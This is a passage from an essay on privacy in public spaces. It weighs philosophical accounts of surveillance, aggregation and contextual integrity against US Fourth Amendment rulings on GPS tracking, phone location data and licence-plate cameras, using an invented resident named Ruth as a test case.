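Tunick reports that Benjamin Goold, who also replied to Ryberg, shared the objection to state-installed cameras. Ryberg answered both critics that other safeguards should deal with misconduct by officials, and that privacy rights should not be used to hamper the police. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that officials will blackmail people, but it doesn't address Lever's point that the state owes people a justification even when its officials behave well.

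Lever's argument puts the burden of proof on the council. She did not claim that street cameras violate people's rights, because that depends on how much good they do and whether the police could get the same results with less intrusion. If the council can justify the cameras on those grounds, Ruth has no complaint under this argument about the footage, and perhaps none about the list.

### From one sighting to a record

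Another reply focuses on what happens when someone collects many sightings, rather than on the watcher. Nissenbaum borrowed an example from the computer scientist Larry Hunter, who wrote about looking out of a window in 1985, long before Ryberg did. Hunter imagined that he and all his neighbours wrote down everything they saw and pooled their notes. They would soon have a detailed profile of everyone who used the street, although each of them had only noted what they could see from a window. He thought the profiles' existence would change how people behaved in public, even if nobody used them.

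Mrs Aremac is a single watcher with an ordinary memory. A better test of a camera network is a street where every house has a Mrs Aremac and they all send their notes to the same filing cabinet. Most people would find that street a disturbing place to live.

In *Driving to the Panopticon* (1995), an article about the road technology of the future, Reiman argued that our privacy depends on more than walls and curtains. Most of what we do in public is scattered over many places and times, so nobody sees more than a small part of it. The Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could see into every cell without the prisoners knowing when he was looking. Reiman argued that a system that gathers the scattered pieces in one place gives its operator something like the guard's view, even if every piece was already visible to somebody. Nissenbaum quotes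 him as saying that with enough public facts, one can work out who a woman's friends are, what she does for fun, and whether she is punctual or faithful.

This explains how Reiman could keep his earlier concession. Ruth has no right to stop a neighbour seeing her on a crowded street, but that neighbour does not know she went to the union office, and the man who saw her there does not know she went to the clinic. She is protected because each of them saw only part of her movements, and the police officer's search removes that protection.

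It also answers Persson and Savulescu, at least in part. Their principle concerns one act that goes on for longer. A list of visits contains facts that no single look does, however long, such as that Ruth goes to the clinic weekly, or that she stopped visiting her friend in March. *Why Extending Actions through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, a direct reply to the two philosophers, goes further, arguing that their principle fails even on their own definition of the right and that they overlook the harm that gawking and stalking do to people's privacy. For example, a man who looks at a woman on a train does nothing wrong, but he does if he keeps staring for forty minutes, even if he learns nothing more about her after the first minute.

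Aggregation does not always hurt the person in the record. Tunick mentions a murder suspect in New York whose subway card showed that he could not have committed the crime. The footage might one day help Ruth too. But she could get that benefit without the police being free to search for her whenever they liked, for instance if she alone could request the record.

### Information that leaves its setting

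Nissenbaum thought that combining records was only part of the problem. People also object when information moves from the setting where they gave it to one where it does not belong. A patient tells her doctor about her health and a loan officer about her debts, and she would be upset if the two shared what she had told them. Each setting has norms, spoken or unspoken, about what information fits there and how much. Nissenbaum said that an act violates "contextual integrity" when it breaks these norms.

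Nissenbaum's argument depends on the claim that norms about collecting and sharing information cover all information, including what is neither secret nor intimate. People are annoyed when a shop assistant demands their address for a cash purchase, and many would be taken aback if a stranger in a public square asked their name. She argues that every part of life has such norms, so no information is "up for grabs" just because somebody could see it. Older theories held that only the private part of life had them.

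She gave a case in which the move had terrible results. A man murdered the American actress Rebecca Schaeffer after getting her address from drivers' records. Drivers had given the state their addresses to get a licence. The public was angry about the murder and about how easily he had found her, and Congress then restricted the sale of such records.

Contextual integrity is a stronger objection to some uses of city cameras than to others. If the council sold Ruth's footage to an insurer, it would plainly move the information out of its setting. So would a plate-reader company that let private customers search records made for the police. But a defender of the cameras can say that streets have always had police officers in them, and that a police search of street footage for a suspect keeps the information in its setting. Nissenbaum admitted that she had no finished theory of settings and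 their norms, so her 1998 paper does not settle this case. Where the police both collect and use the record, the objection has to rest mainly on her point about aggregation.

Nissenbaum did have an answer to the claim that people who go out have "let the cat out of the bag". Exposing something to view is different from giving up control of it. Anyone may read a published book, but copyright law still stops readers from printing and selling their own copies. She did not think that people own facts about themselves, but she thought the law could separate seeing from using in a similar way. That makes the knock-down argument much weaker, because the restrictions would fall on people who compile and sell information, and nobody would have to avert their eyes.

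### Anonymity in a crowd

Reiman and Nissenbaum were mostly concerned with what others could learn about people. Véliz's *In the Privacy of Our Streets* (2018) begins with what people seek in public space. Home often offers little privacy, because families ask questions and neighbours listen through walls. Someone who wants to be alone with her thoughts, or to talk to a friend without her husband hearing, may do better in a busy café. In a large enough crowd, nobody pays attention to anyone in particular. If cameras can identify each face, people lose this refuge, and those with small or unhappy homes lose the most.

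Véliz accepted that going out always involves some exposure. Her argument depends on distinguishing exposure that nobody can avoid from invasions that somebody could. People cannot share a street without seeing one another, though good manners soften this. If you meet a colleague holding hands with someone, and he blushes and turns to a shop window, you walk past and don't mention it. But people can enjoy the street without following others, publishing photographs of them in distress, or tracking shoppers by their phones.

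People need safe streets, so cameras that prevent crime might count as unavoidable exposure. Véliz replied that the evidence on whether cameras deter crime is contradictory, and that some studies found street lighting just as effective. She added that an operator can abuse even a necessary camera by keeping footage longer than needed or tracking people without reasonable suspicion. Her objection to safety cameras is therefore partly factual, and better evidence could weaken it.

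Véliz held that people lose privacy only when somebody gains access to them or their information. If a man finds a woman's diary and does not read it, she has lost none. By that reasoning, Ruth has lost no privacy if nobody has viewed a year of footage of her, although the footage puts her at risk. Véliz could still object to the risk, since she thought that people can only use the streets fully if they trust others not to look where they should not. But that objection is about Ruth's security, and a council could largely meet it with strict controls on access.

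### Watching people who want an audience

Stahl (2020) points out in *Privacy in Public* that most defences of privacy in public work only for activities that are accidentally public, such as shopping and travelling to work, which people would do unobserved if they could. A speaker at a demonstration wants attention, so it is hard to say that the police invade her privacy by listening. Yet many people are uneasy when police photograph peaceful protesters, as they did at a Black Lives Matter protest in New York's Grand Central Station in 2015.

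The usual explanation of the harm is that surveillance frightens people into silence. Stahl accepted that this happens, but thought the explanation focused on the fear of punishment and missed a separate harm to the debate itself. He relied on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that political decisions become legitimate when citizens argue openly and try to persuade one another with reasons.

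Suppose Ruth argues at a rally that the government should act on an environmental crisis. Most of the audience weigh her reasons, but a plainclothes officer writes down her name and what she said, as evidence of what she believes and might do. Ruth can no longer make her argument without adding to her file. If she knows this, she can rationally choose her words partly for the officer. Her listeners know it too, so they have grounds to wonder whether she means what she says. As this suspicion spreads, her arguments lose their power to persuade, however sincere she is. Stahl concluded that such surveillance damages the debate that democratic governments need for their legitimacy.

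Stahl's argument is clever, but it depends on listeners reasoning as he describes. Audiences know that politicians choose their words tactically, and they still argue about what politicians say. Stahl claimed only that the damage occurs in some cases and grows with the stakes. He thought that occasional monitoring, or recording for short-term use, might not reach that level. He saw the main danger as systematic surveillance combined with long retention. He said large-scale monitoring of traffic or shopping threatens democracy less directly, even if it is wrong for other reasons.

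This means the same city camera can be more objectionable in one place than another. Stahl is very concerned about a year of footage from the square where people hold demonstrations, though not much about a year of it from outside a garden centre. A facial recognition camera at a march is also a serious concern if the police keep what it records.

### Being seen by chance and being followed

Tunick proposed a test meant to specify how much privacy people can expect when they go out. He was writing about American law, in which a police search usually needs a warrant if it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Judges had allowed the police to attach GPS trackers to cars without warrants, reasoning that anyone could have seen the cars on the road. Tunick thought they were wrong about what could have been seen.

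He began with a "plain view principle", which holds that we cannot reasonably expect privacy in something in plain view of anyone using legitimate means of observation, but otherwise we can. A man who takes drugs in the open area of a public toilet has no complaint if an officer walks in, but a man who takes them in a closed cubicle does if the officer climbs into a ventilator shaft and watches him through a hole in the ceiling.

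To decide which means are legitimate, Tunick added a "mischance principle", which holds that we cannot reasonably expect to keep a fact private if somebody could discover it by accident or without snooping. A snoop is someone who gets information that he should know is not meant for him and that nobody could have found by accident. Your neighbour wrongs you if he searches your bin and reads your letters, but not if an animal tears open the rubbish bag and the wind carries the same letters to his drive.

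Tunick left open how likely the accident has to be. If a bare possibility were enough, a tornado could scatter the contents of any bin, and people would have to shred everything they threw away to keep it private. He preferred a standard that does not require people to take extreme or expensive precautions.

On this test, Ruth has to accept that her neighbour may see her outside the clinic, because that can happen to anyone by chance. But nobody learns by chance where she went every day for a year. They would have to follow her, and most people would be frightened and angry if a stranger did that for weeks. Tunick therefore thinks people can reasonably expect not to be followed without their consent. The same applies to an officer who, without a warrant or some compelling public interest, uses cameras on every corner to trace a suspect from place to place.

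Tunick saw two harms in being followed. People who know they are being followed become anxious and change what they do. Even those who do not know lose control of information they might have good reason to keep private, such as a visit to a psychologist or an interview with their employer's competitor, which is why a follower who never gets caught still does something wrong.

A single camera that films a house's front door may be acceptable under this test, since anyone could stand in the street and see who goes in. Tunick noted possible objections to it without pursuing them. But he thought that if cameras covered all public places, and the operator kept the images without adequate safeguards against combining them into a record of someone's movements, the cameras' presence alone would be objectionable. So if nothing stops the police from searching the year of footage, Ruth has a complaint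 even before anyone searches it.

### When cameras change what people expect

Tests based on expectations share a circularity problem. If privacy protects only what people can reasonably expect to keep private, and that depends on what others usually do, then any operator could make its surveillance acceptable by doing more of it. Today Ruth may expect that nobody keeps a list of her visits. Suppose the police then install cameras throughout the town and start listing everyone's visits. After ten years everybody knows about the lists, so nobody can reasonably expect to avoid them, and on these tests the police no longer violate anyone's privacy.

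Sometimes a way of watching people becomes common and there is nothing wrong with it. Tunick cites the sociologist Erving Goffman's report that Shetland Islanders, with their seafaring tradition, commonly used pocket telescopes to see how far their neighbours had got with the year's work. An islander could not reasonably complain about being seen in this way. But eavesdropping was also common in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and that did not justify it. Tunick concludes that prevalence is only one consideration, and that a widespread practice can still be illegitimate if the privacy it takes away is too valuable.

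This avoids the circularity, but if the value of privacy can override expectations whenever the two conflict, expectations decide only the cases in which little is at stake. Tunick's test then can't settle much without an argument about why privacy matters. Surveys of what people expect have the same problem, since cameras may already have changed the attitudes that the surveys measure.

Nissenbaum saw that the problem threatened her own theory. If the norms of each setting are only current conventions, people will get used to new ones, and objections to surveillance will fade. She cited a judge who thought that people can no longer expect privacy from aircraft because aircraft fly overhead so regularly. Nissenbaum therefore said that at least some norms must protect something of independent value. She found such a value in the work of James Rachels, who argued that people need to control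 who knows what about them to have different kinds of relationship. For example, a woman could not relate to her friends differently than to her employer if both always knew the same things about her.

In *Privacy in Public* (2014), the American law professor Reidenberg proposed judging privacy by what people are doing when someone observes them, instead of by what privacy they expect. He argued that surveillance by governments and companies had made citizens so transparent that no expectation of privacy could survive. Under his test, "governance-related" acts would be open to scrutiny, while "private-regarding" acts would be protected even if anybody could see them, so a visit to a clinic would be protected however many cameras recorded it.

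Reidenberg's proposal avoids the circularity, but someone has to decide which acts are governance-related. Brincker, in *Privacy in public and the contextual conditions of agency*, asked from whose perspective this should be decided, and thought Reidenberg had assumed a consensus that does not exist. Ruth's clinic might be an abortion clinic in a country that is arguing about abortion, and her visit to the union office could be classified either way. The test may also expose the activity Stahl most wanted to protect. Taking part in a march looks governance-related, so on a simple reading the police could record everyone who went. Reidenberg wanted to preserve public scrutiny of government, and he could reply that this covers officials' conduct and not the citizens who criticise it, but the test would then need more than the two labels.

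Brincker also criticised Nissenbaum for judging settings by the norms that people already have. If everyone expects a company to share their data and change its terms without warning, she asked, how could existing norms give grounds for calling this wrong? Some of Nissenbaum's wording justifies the criticism, but Nissenbaum had already called for norms that rest on more than convention in the 1998 paper. Stahl objected more precisely that Nissenbaum did not say which goods the norms of political life protect, and he used Habermas to try to fill that gap.

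Brincker's own solution starts from how people decide what to do. Before acting in front of others, a person needs a rough idea of who can perceive her, what power they have over her and what she owes them. Animals do something similar. Some hide from predators, while others gather in groups where each one is visible but hard to single out. Hiding always means hiding from somebody, so an animal cannot hide effectively from a predator it knows nothing about. Brincker called the human version relational privacy.

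Brincker argued that modern surveillance takes away the knowledge people need to decide how to act. It creates what she called unbounded contexts, in which hidden audiences, including some that do not exist yet, may see and use what a person does. In her example, young people joke online without breaking the law, then discover years later that someone has classed them as high risk and that they cannot get affordable insurance. She compared acting under these conditions to throwing a ball at a target that keeps jumping.

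Her account is not circular, because more cameras cannot solve this problem. Ruth can get used to surveillance and still not know who will see the footage next year. The account does imply that openness would help. If the council published who could search the footage and for what purpose, and reliably deleted it after a week, Ruth would know roughly whom she was dealing with. The account is weakest in claiming that people need this knowledge to act freely, since most people carry on in streets full of cameras. Brincker says that they do so through a kind of denial, which is plausible but needs evidence about how people behave.

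### Which accounts depend on consent

The table shows what each writer's reasoning implies for Ruth. None of them discussed her case, but the reasoning of each would permit her neighbour's glance.

| Writer | Footage kept for a year | Searchable list of her visits | Would her consent settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryberg | No violation of a privacy right | Other safeguards should deal with misuse | She has no privacy right to waive |
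| Lever | Wrong if the state cannot justify it | Wrong if the state cannot justify it | No, the state still owes a public justification |
| Nissenbaum | Wrong if it leaves its setting | Wrong | Only if she agreed to the compiling |
| Véliz | Wrong if kept longer than necessary | Wrong without reasonable suspicion | Not entirely, because the street is shared |
| Stahl | Wrong if it systematically covers political activity | Wrong if it covers political activity | No |
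| Tunick | Wrong without safeguards against tracking | Wrong without a warrant or compelling need | Yes |
| Reidenberg | Protects her private-regarding acts | Protects her private-regarding acts | The kind of act matters more |
| Brincker | Wrong if she cannot know who may use it | Wrong if she cannot know who may use it | No, the conditions of action matter more |

For Tunick, the wrong is following people without their consent, so the police would do nothing wrong by tracking Ruth if she had freely agreed to it. Philosophers who define privacy as control give consent a similar role. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021), in *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*, defend a version of this view based on "negative control", which is roughly the ability to stop someone who tries to get at information about you. A camera network without an opt-out takes away that ability. But Ruth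 cannot stop the neighbour at the window either, so control theories have to explain why she needs control over the list but not over the neighbour's glance. The arguments about aggregation are the natural place to look for an explanation.

For Véliz, Stahl and Brincker, part of the damage is to something people share, so one person's agreement cannot repair it. Véliz compared the loss of privacy to litter and pollution. Each small act seems harmless, people notice the damage late, and by then it may be hard to reverse. She thought a wrong could occur even if everyone using the street knew about the invasions and did not mind. Stahl similarly concluded that if surveillance damages the debate that gives majorities their authority, there is a limit to the surveillance a majority can approve.

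An opt-out would therefore satisfy only some critics. If the town let residents exclude their faces from its searches, Tunick would have little objection on behalf of those who had a fair chance to do so. Stahl would still object to the cameras in the square, because Ruth's listeners could not tell whether she had opted out, and the people who stayed in the system would still be speaking for the record.

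None of these writers thinks that going outside means agreeing to the list. Véliz says so directly, and adds that people who seem not to mind surveillance may have resigned themselves to it. Like the fan at the televised match, people accept only some things by turning up. Nissenbaum pointed out that shoppers let other customers see what is in their trolleys, but have not agreed to let anyone compile and sell the information.

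## What United States courts have decided about tracking in public

Ruth is invented, but American police have compiled many lists like hers, and defendants have asked judges to throw them out as evidence. These cases depend on the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. To search for evidence, the police generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only after finding probable cause, a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. If what the police did was not a search, they needed neither a warrant nor a good reason, so most of the argument is about what counts as a search.

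An officer may search a car without a warrant if the driver voluntarily agrees. But judges who let the police track cars on public roads rarely rely on consent. They hold that the driver had no privacy on the road, so the police did not need permission. Whether people could have avoided the tracking comes up only indirectly, when judges ask if somebody revealed their movements by choice.

### What people reveal by choice

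The modern test for a Fourth Amendment search comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth where Charles Katz was placing bets. Until then the Supreme Court had mostly asked whether the police had trespassed on somebody's property, and the agents never entered the booth. The Court ruled for Katz anyway, because the amendment "protects people, not places". Later courts adopted the test in Justice Harlan's separate opinion, which says the police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that the person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable.

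Katz's telephone booth was partly glass, so passers-by could see him talking. The Court thought he had still kept the conversation private by shutting the door, and it noted how important public telephones had become to private communication. So even in 1967, people kept some privacy in public, and the Court considered how much they relied on what the police were monitoring.

Two cases in the 1970s narrowed the protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators got a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police had a telephone company record the numbers a man dialled. The Court found no search in either case, reasoning that both men had voluntarily given the information to a company and had taken the risk that the company would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine, and it rests on the same assumption-of-risk argument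 used to answer critics of cameras. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in *Smith* that it was idle to speak of people assuming a risk when they had no realistic alternative, and few people in 1979 could manage without a telephone.

*United States v. Knotts* (1983) applied similar reasoning to roads. Police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and used it to help them follow the car carrying the drum from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements, because he voluntarily shows anyone who looks which way he is going and where he stops. This is the closest thing in American law to the stay-away defence, though the Court did not ask whether the driver had any other way to travel. When the defendant warned that police would be able to watch any citizen around the clock, the Court answered that different principles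 might apply if they ever used "dragnet type law enforcement practices". A year later, *United States v. Karo* held that using a beeper to find out what was inside a private house was a search.

The Supreme Court decided in 1986 that drivers cannot expect privacy in an identifying number that the law requires them to leave visible from outside the car. Lower courts have extended this to licence plates, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia noted in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), a challenge to a city's plate readers. The driver's choice can't justify the rule, since the state orders everyone who drives to display a plate. A better justification is that plates exist so that other people can identify cars. That supports reading a plate when there is a reason to identify the car, but it does little to justify keeping a record of where the car has been.

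### Records that people cannot help leaving

The question that *Knotts* left open arose again in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for four weeks. Five justices decided the case on the old ground of trespass, because the officers had put a device on Jones's property. In two other opinions, an overlapping group of five thought that tracking a car for that long also invaded the driver's privacy. Justice Alito argued that people had never expected the police to record every movement of a car for weeks, because using officers to do it would have cost too much. Justice Sotomayor listed trips a tracker could reveal, such as visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a union meeting.

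American lawyers call this aggregation argument the mosaic theory. In 2010, the appeals court in the *Jones* case reasoned that someone who knows all of another person's travels can work out whether he goes to church every week, drinks heavily or cheats on his wife, and so learns "not just one such fact about a person, but all such facts".

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the theory part of a majority opinion. Investigators of a series of shop robberies had obtained phone company records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. One company's records covered 127 days. All the records together located him about a hundred times a day, each time to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical ...", even though many of them take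 place in public, and that the police had needed a warrant to get the records.

The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, since Carpenter's phone company already had the records. The Court refused to apply it, partly because location records reveal far more than bank slips and dialled numbers, and partly because Carpenter had not really shared them. A phone generates them whenever it is on, whatever its owner does, and phones had become "indispensable to participation in modern society". Carpenter could have left no trail by giving up his phone, but the Court did not think that option made the sharing voluntary. It had in effect accepted Marshall's objection, at least for one kind of record. Its reasoning is also close to Olsaretti's, in that an alternative exists but is too burdensome to count.

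Two limits in *Carpenter* still protect cities' use of cameras. The Court called its decision narrow and confined it to seven days or more of cell-tower records. It also said it was not questioning "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras". It did not say how many security cameras a city could connect before they no longer counted as conventional.

A federal appeals court considered a version of that question in 2021. Baltimore's police had hired a company to fly planes over the city, photographing about 90 per cent of it for an estimated twelve hours a day and keeping the images for 45 days. Each person appeared as a blurred dot, but officers could combine a dot's path with other evidence to identify the person. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, a closely divided Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and three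 neighbouring states, held that the police had conducted a warrantless search by looking at the images. The majority compared the programme to fitting everyone in the city with an ankle monitor, at least while they were outdoors in daylight.

A Baltimore resident could escape the planes only by staying indoors, going out after dark or waiting for bad weather. The court did not base its decision on this, but the difficulty of escape explains why the case was easier than one about cameras on poles. The judges said people know that a security camera may film them or an officer may follow them for a while, but that recording everyone's daytime movements for 45 days goes far beyond either.

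### Opting in to Location History

Carpenter had no practical way to keep a phone and avoid the records. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Chatrie v. United States* whether the answer changes when people turn on the tracking themselves.

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Footage showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside a boundary around a crime scene. Google held the data because its Location History service logged a user's phone about every two minutes to within about twenty metres, and could show which floor of a building it was on. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during an hour around the robbery. Officers chose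 nine of them and saw where they had been over two hours, inside and outside the boundary. They then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

The justices decided, six to three, that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. The government had argued that Chatrie, unlike Carpenter, had chosen to expose his movements, because Location History was optional and users had to turn it on. It pointed out that only about a third of Google's account holders had done so, as evidence that people could live without the service.

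Kagan first answered by describing how Google got people to agree. It prompted them to turn the service on when they opened an account, when they set up an Android phone, and when they set up certain apps. It often warned that the device would not "work correctly" otherwise. Google did not say in the prompt how often or how precisely it would log their location, or that the police might get the log. Once on, the service ran constantly in the background, even if users deleted the app they had used to start it. Kagan found it hard to see how anyone in that position had shared, in the normal sense of the word, a catalogue of their movements.

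Her second answer was that the one-third figure was almost certainly too low, because it seemed to count account holders in countries such as China, where collecting the data is illegal. But she also denied that a more accurate figure would settle whether a user's choice was voluntary. The government's lawyer had suggested that the case would be "much closer" if 80 per cent of users had turned the service on. Kagan asked where the line would be, whether users would lose their protection if a popular feature went out of fashion, and what would happen if nearly everyone in one age group used it but few others did. Neither a user nor a police officer could know in advance whether enough people had turned the feature on for the Constitution to apply.

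The same questions pose a problem for a city that cites the number of people who avoid its cameras as evidence that others could too. If a third of a town's drivers never pass a plate reader, that does not show that the other two-thirds could have done the same, since they may live or work in different places. Under the city's argument, a driver's privacy would also depend on the routes her neighbours happened to take.

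Kagan's last and most general answer was that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, from sending an email to saving a photograph, requires some kind of opt-in, and nearly all of it leaves information with a company. The government wanted to protect only the act of carrying a phone that is switched on, but people carry phones to use what is on them. A phone user therefore does not share private information with the world "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

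This goes further than *Carpenter*. On the government's figures, two-thirds of account holders had refused Location History without apparent hardship, so Chatrie probably had an acceptable alternative. The majority still found that he had not voluntarily given up his privacy, because Google had told him too little and he was using his phone in an ordinary way. The opt-out argument assumes that people can refuse a camera network only by leaving public space, which critics struggle to prove for most cities. Under Kagan's reasoning, they might not need to prove it. A driver who could have taken another road but was not told about the plate readers is in much the same position as Chatrie.

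Cities can answer that Kagan was explaining why Chatrie had not lost an expectation of privacy by giving records to a company. A police department that runs its own cameras does not need the third-party doctrine, because it can cite *Knotts* to argue that the driver never had an expectation of privacy on the road.

### Why two hours was enough

The government's main argument in *Chatrie* was that two hours of data was too little to matter. *Carpenter* had left open whether the police could look at data from a shorter period without a warrant, and the beeper in *Knotts* had helped officers follow a car for hours.

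The majority rejected a grace period for several reasons. A short record can be as revealing as a long one if it shows a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. Location History also let the police pick a place, such as a clinic or a political rally, and see who had been there, without starting from a particular person.

The U.S. Supreme Court also said that whether something is a search has never depended on how much information the police obtain. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes. What the police find doesn't matter either, because they cannot know that when they start. The government had conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would probably be a search, but said the justices need not worry about that because Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought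 that the government had conceded the argument by saying this.

The short two-hour window mattered even less because Google had stored everything and the police could choose in hindsight which two hours to take. Kagan called this "a virtual panopticon", the same comparison Reiman made in 1995 about road technology. On this view, the threat comes from the amount of data stored, and taking only a small part does not reduce it. A rule based on hours would also be hard to apply. Under a six-hour limit, for example, it would be unclear whether an officer could ask for the morning's data and then, after a short break, the afternoon's.

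She gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not help the government. First, a beeper is a crude device that helps officers keep up with a car, while Location History tracks people without officers having to follow them. Second, the beeper had tracked a car on public roads, whereas people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political party offices.

These two reasons support opposite conclusions about city cameras. A searchable network of plate readers is much more like Location History than like a beeper, since it records everyone in advance and lets the police look back. But it records cars only on roads, where *Knotts* found no reasonable expectation of privacy. Because the majority gave both reasons without ranking them, lower courts can follow either.

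Because a search can be reasonable and the police had a warrant, the Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was good enough. Justice Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, thought it was not, because it let officers choose whom to investigate further without going back to a judge. The officers had first asked for full details on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. So where tracking counts as a search, American law requires an independent official to approve the search and limit its scope, but does not require the consent of the people tracked.

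### Gorsuch, Alito and Barrett

Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but rejected the *Katz* test altogether. He said that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect, and that judges are badly placed to decide either. He also asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two was a search if an officer could tail him for just as long without a warrant.

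Gorsuch began with the text of the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Effects are personal property, and he thought Chatrie owned his Location History. Google's terms called it the user's information. Chatrie could edit it, delete it or take it elsewhere, and Google had promised to keep others out. People still own property they leave with someone else, such as a car they leave with a valet.

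This approach avoids the circularity in tests based on expectations, because more surveillance cannot change who owns a diary. It would do little for people on the street, though. A driver does not own the city's photographs of her car and cannot edit or delete them, so it is hard to see how police examine her effects when they search a plate-reader database. Gorsuch did not discuss street cameras. A state could perhaps change this result by giving drivers property rights in the records.

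Justice Samuel Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* had helped start this line of cases, dissented. He thought the Court should not have taken the case. Google had moved Location History onto users' own devices in 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants, and Chatrie was almost certain to lose anyway because the officers had relied on a warrant in good faith. Alito also thought Chatrie had knowingly given Google his location in return for a service and had accepted that Google might pass it on. Most account holders did without Location History, which Alito took as strong evidence that it was not an indispensable part of life.

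Alito accused the majority of requiring a warrant no matter "how feasibly users may opt out". That describes the ruling fairly, and it is the strongest statement in the case of the view that it matters whether people have an easy alternative. Kagan had no good answer to his argument that bank cards are now about as hard to live without as phones and leave an equally revealing trail, yet the Court still lets the police get bank records without a warrant.

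In a one-paragraph opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* and joined the parts of Alito's dissent that applied it and the older precedents. She wrote that Chatrie could not reasonably expect to keep private the "public movements that he voluntarily disclosed to Google". Because she relied on the movements being public and the disclosure being voluntary, she might still side with a person whose phone had tracked him without any choice on his part. Her vote on plate readers is harder to guess, because they record only public movements but give drivers no chance to decline. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent in which Alito said the Court should not have taken the case.

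### Three rulings on plate readers

Until 2026, the police nearly always won plate-reader cases. Most defendants challenged only a few sightings. The legal blog post *N.D.Ohio* reproduces a list of these cases from *United States v. Sturdivant*, a 2025 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. One case involved two images, another three locations, and a third about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks. The largest clear count was 106 sightings at 33 locations over four and a half months, and the police won that case too. In *Sturdivant*, which concerned a man charged with a series of robberies, Judge Calabrese let the prosecution use the plate-reader evidence. But he called the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question" and warned that such evidence would be at risk without a warrant.

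The three main rulings of 2026 came from federal trial judges in Virginia, Oklahoma and Alabama.

| | Norfolk, Virginia | Oklahoma | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 January | 1 October | Late November |
| Who complained | Two drivers whom the police did not suspect | A woman charged with drug trafficking | A man charged with taking a minor across state lines for sex |
| What they challenged | Recording every car and storing the data for 21 days | A search of one car's history over a month | A search of the database |
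| Was it a search? | No | Yes | No |
| Main reason | The cameras miss most of a driver's movements | The police can catalogue anyone's movements and use them at will | The system gives snapshots, and only of people who pass a camera |
| Appeal | Before the Fourth Circuit | None announced by 7 October | A defendant normally has to wait for a conviction |

In the Norfolk case, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued the city over 176 Flock cameras, which photographed each of them hundreds of times in a few months. Judge Mark Davis refused to dismiss the suit, but a year later, after seeing the evidence, he ruled for the city. He wrote that plate readers could one day become too intrusive, but that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

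Davis first had to decide what the two drivers, Schmidt and Arrington, could challenge. The cameras photograph every car, and officers later search the stored images. The drivers could challenge the photographing, because it happened to them constantly, but not the searches, because no officer had ever looked up their plates. The city argued that photographs reveal no one's movements until someone looks at them. If that were right, drivers could almost never stop such a system. Suits over the photographs would always fail, and few drivers could sue over a search, because hardly anyone could know that the police had searched for them. Davis thought the city's argument, if correct, would win it the case, but he chose not to rely on it. He asked instead what the police could learn if they did search.

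Davis answered that the police would learn too little from the cameras, which stood at 75 places in a city of 66 square miles. He compared their view to one of Baltimore's aerial photographs under a sheet of black paper with 75 holes in it. The police might see a car at a junction and again an hour later some miles away, but would not know where it had stopped in between. They could sometimes link a driver to one church or one business, but so could an officer parked outside. The drivers replied that detectives could fill the gaps with other evidence, as they had done with the dots in Baltimore. Davis said that the planes had recorded whole journeys by themselves, whereas in Norfolk the police would have to reconstruct journeys mostly from other evidence.

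Judge Davis did not ask whether Schmidt or Arrington could have driven around the cameras. His opinion does mention that Norfolk's police considered how easily a criminal could avoid the cameras when they chose the sites. They put cameras at the main routes into and out of the city, which made the cameras harder for everyone else to avoid too. Yet under Davis's test, a driver who cannot get to work without passing a camera has no claim as long as the system loses track of her afterwards.

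Davis also gave weight to a Virginia law that took effect in July 2025. It cut the storage period from 30 days to 21, stopped the police from sharing the data outside the state, limited the purposes of police searches and set up audits. He took the law as some evidence of what the public considers reasonable. A vote by elected legislators is better evidence of agreement than the presence of cars on the road. But it is collective authorisation, and the database also includes drivers who opposed the law.

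Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where Soyfer and Frommer (2026) filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* for them in April. A week later, the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) supported them, arguing that the technology's wide-ranging capabilities make its use a search. The appeal was still pending in October.

The Oklahoma case, *United States v. Kyle*, began when a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County noticed Melisa Kyle's Californian plate. He searched Flock's national database for her car, giving as reasons "traffic violation" and "investigation". According to Reason's *Despite a Notable Victory in Oklahoma* (2026), he had not yet seen any violation, but Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*, reports that he had seen her change lanes without signalling. The search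 returned more than fifty sightings across several states in a month. He stopped the car, questioned her about her travels and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

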